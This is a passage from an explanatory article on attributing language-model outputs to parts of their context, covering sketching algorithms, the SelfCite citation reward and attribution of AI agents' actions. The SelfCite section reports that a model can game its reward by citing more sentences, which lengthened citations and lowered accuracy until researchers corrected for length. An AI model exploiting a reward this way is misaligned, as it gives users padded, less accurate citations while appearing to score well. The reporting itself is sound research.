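The last column averages to (2, 3) because the other entries cancel. The real algorithm draws complex random numbers instead of signs because the higher degrees require them. It differentiates the gradient along the random vector instead of building the table. One such computation, called a sketch, gives the products for every degree up to a chosen limit.

Estimates from a small number of sketches are noisy, and much noisier for some tokens than others. The algorithm discards the most extreme values before averaging. It also uses the sketches to estimate the likely error for each token, then runs the model to get exact values for the tokens with the largest estimated errors. The squared errors have a bounded sum, so for a target accuracy ε, only about 1/ε tokens can have a squared error above roughly ε.

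The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every degree r ≥ 1 and every B > 0

Here ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of degree r, and α is a function that must be finite at B = 4. The coefficients must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/4ʳ. If they do, then with a probability of 99% every estimate is within a constant multiple of ε of the exact value, after a number of runs of order

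√log(1/ε) / ε

or of order n, if that is smaller. A direct adaptation of an earlier method for training data, which sketches φ instead of its gradient, would need roughly log(n)/ε² runs.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No algorithm that accesses the model only through values of φ, its gradients and the derivatives of those gradients along chosen directions can do better by more than a constant factor. In the hard case, φ has only second-degree terms, and the task becomes estimating a matrix's diagonal from its products with vectors. The bound doesn't rule out a faster algorithm that uses the network's structure in other ways.

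Stability is a strong assumption. For a single attention head, α(4) is infinite if any token that affects the output has more than a quarter of the attention, because its terms then shrink too slowly. The constants in the proof are also so large that ε = 0.01 and a 99% chance of success require more than 100,000 evaluations, so the proven version would save no evaluations on a prompt with fewer tokens than that. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives of several orders.

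The experiment used far fewer sketches than the proof requires. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 12 short passages and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. It had the largest gradient, so they calculated the effect of its removal exactly and left it in the prompt while sketching the other eleven. They ran 128 trials with eight sketches each, and found that:

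- the estimated size of the coefficients fell from each degree to the next, up to the fourth
- the estimates varied less between trials than those from sketches of φ itself
- the estimated errors closely tracked the actual variation between trials for the four passages they displayed

The shrinking coefficients are consistent with stability, but only after the researchers set aside the passage with the largest effect. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say they are intended as a proof of concept. For 12 passages, they note, computing every score directly may be faster. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the algorithm saves computation on the long prompts it is meant for.

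### Rewarding citations by their removal effect

Removal effects can also help train a model to cite its sources. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start with a model that writes a list of sentence numbers after each statement. For a statement r, a context C and a set E of cited sentences, they define

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

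The drop is the leave-one-out score of the whole set and measures whether the cited sentences are necessary. The hold measures whether they are sufficient. The reward is the sum of the two, in which the term for the full context cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Each candidate citation therefore takes two runs. The simplest use is to sample ten candidates per statement and keep the one with the highest reward. Alternatively, the researchers train the model to prefer the winning citations to its original ones. They tested both on LongBench-Cite, where F1 combines how fully the cited sentences support a statement with how few of them are irrelevant:

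| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs per statement | 68.9 |
| Original citation model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

A model can increase its reward just by citing more sentences, which tends to increase both the drop and the hold. When the researchers trained on the winning citations without correcting for length, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They then padded the shorter losing citations with random nearby sentences to remove the difference in length, and F1 rose to 71.5.

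GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The gains therefore show that the citations support the statements better, but they do not show that the model used the cited sentences. The reward is also a weak signal for facts the model already knows.

### Tracing an agent's actions

The same scores can help explain an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search or email. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, from August 2026, tested this on 1,349 records of agents at work. In each record, annotators had marked one earlier step as the main cause of an action. The table shows how often each method ranked that step first:

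| Action to explain | Leave-one-out | Incremental score |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| Unsafe action | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| Refusal | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All actions | 53.7% | 36.9% |

Leave-one-out was much less accurate when other steps separated the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, it ranked the marked cause first in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when there were steps in between. For refusals, the figures were 95% and 45%. When an agent was carrying out the user's task and there were steps in between, leave-one-out succeeded in only 12% of cases, compared with 47% for the incremental score.

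Redundancy probably explains much of this last result. If a user asks for a hotel booking and the agent has already searched for hotels, deleting the request leaves the search in the record, and booking a room is still a natural next step. The request then gets a low score even though it led to both the search and the booking. That score can correctly measure the effect of removal, so the 53.7% measures agreement with the annotators, not how accurately leave-one-out measures removal effects. The annotations also came partly from language models, and some records allow more than one reasonable explanation.

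Tracing influence backwards in stages may help identify distant causes. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite recursively through an agent's conversation instead of scoring all the earlier text in a single pass. The recursive version did better on every measure with all four models tested.

### What a fixed response hides

Deleting the hotel request leaves the agent's later steps in place, although the agent would probably never have taken them without the request. Scoring a fixed response has the same limitation, because the score measures how likely the model is to repeat its original words, not what it would have written without the passage.

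The score can therefore be small even when removing a passage changes the answer. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.51 and removing a passage lowers this to 0.45, the score is only 0.13, but "no" is now the more likely answer. The score can also be large when the answer stays the same. If the model copied an unusual phrase from a passage, removing the passage might make that phrase a hundred times less probable, which gives a score of 4.6, even though the model would still make the same point in other words.

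*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares answers instead. The model writes a new answer without the piece of information, and a second model judges whether it matches the original. The researchers then use these comparisons to train models to report which information affected their answers. Comparing answers comes closer to measuring what most users want to know, but it takes more compute. A model can score a fixed response in one pass but has to write a new answer token by token, and in these experiments an answer with its reasoning could run to 8,192 tokens. Answers also vary by chance, so a single comparison can be misleading.

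*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing an agent's steps because a record with a missing step is out of distribution. It instead resamples the step, drawing another action the agent could have taken at that point. As with resampled words, a step the agent would almost always have taken gets a score near zero, even if the final decision depended on it.
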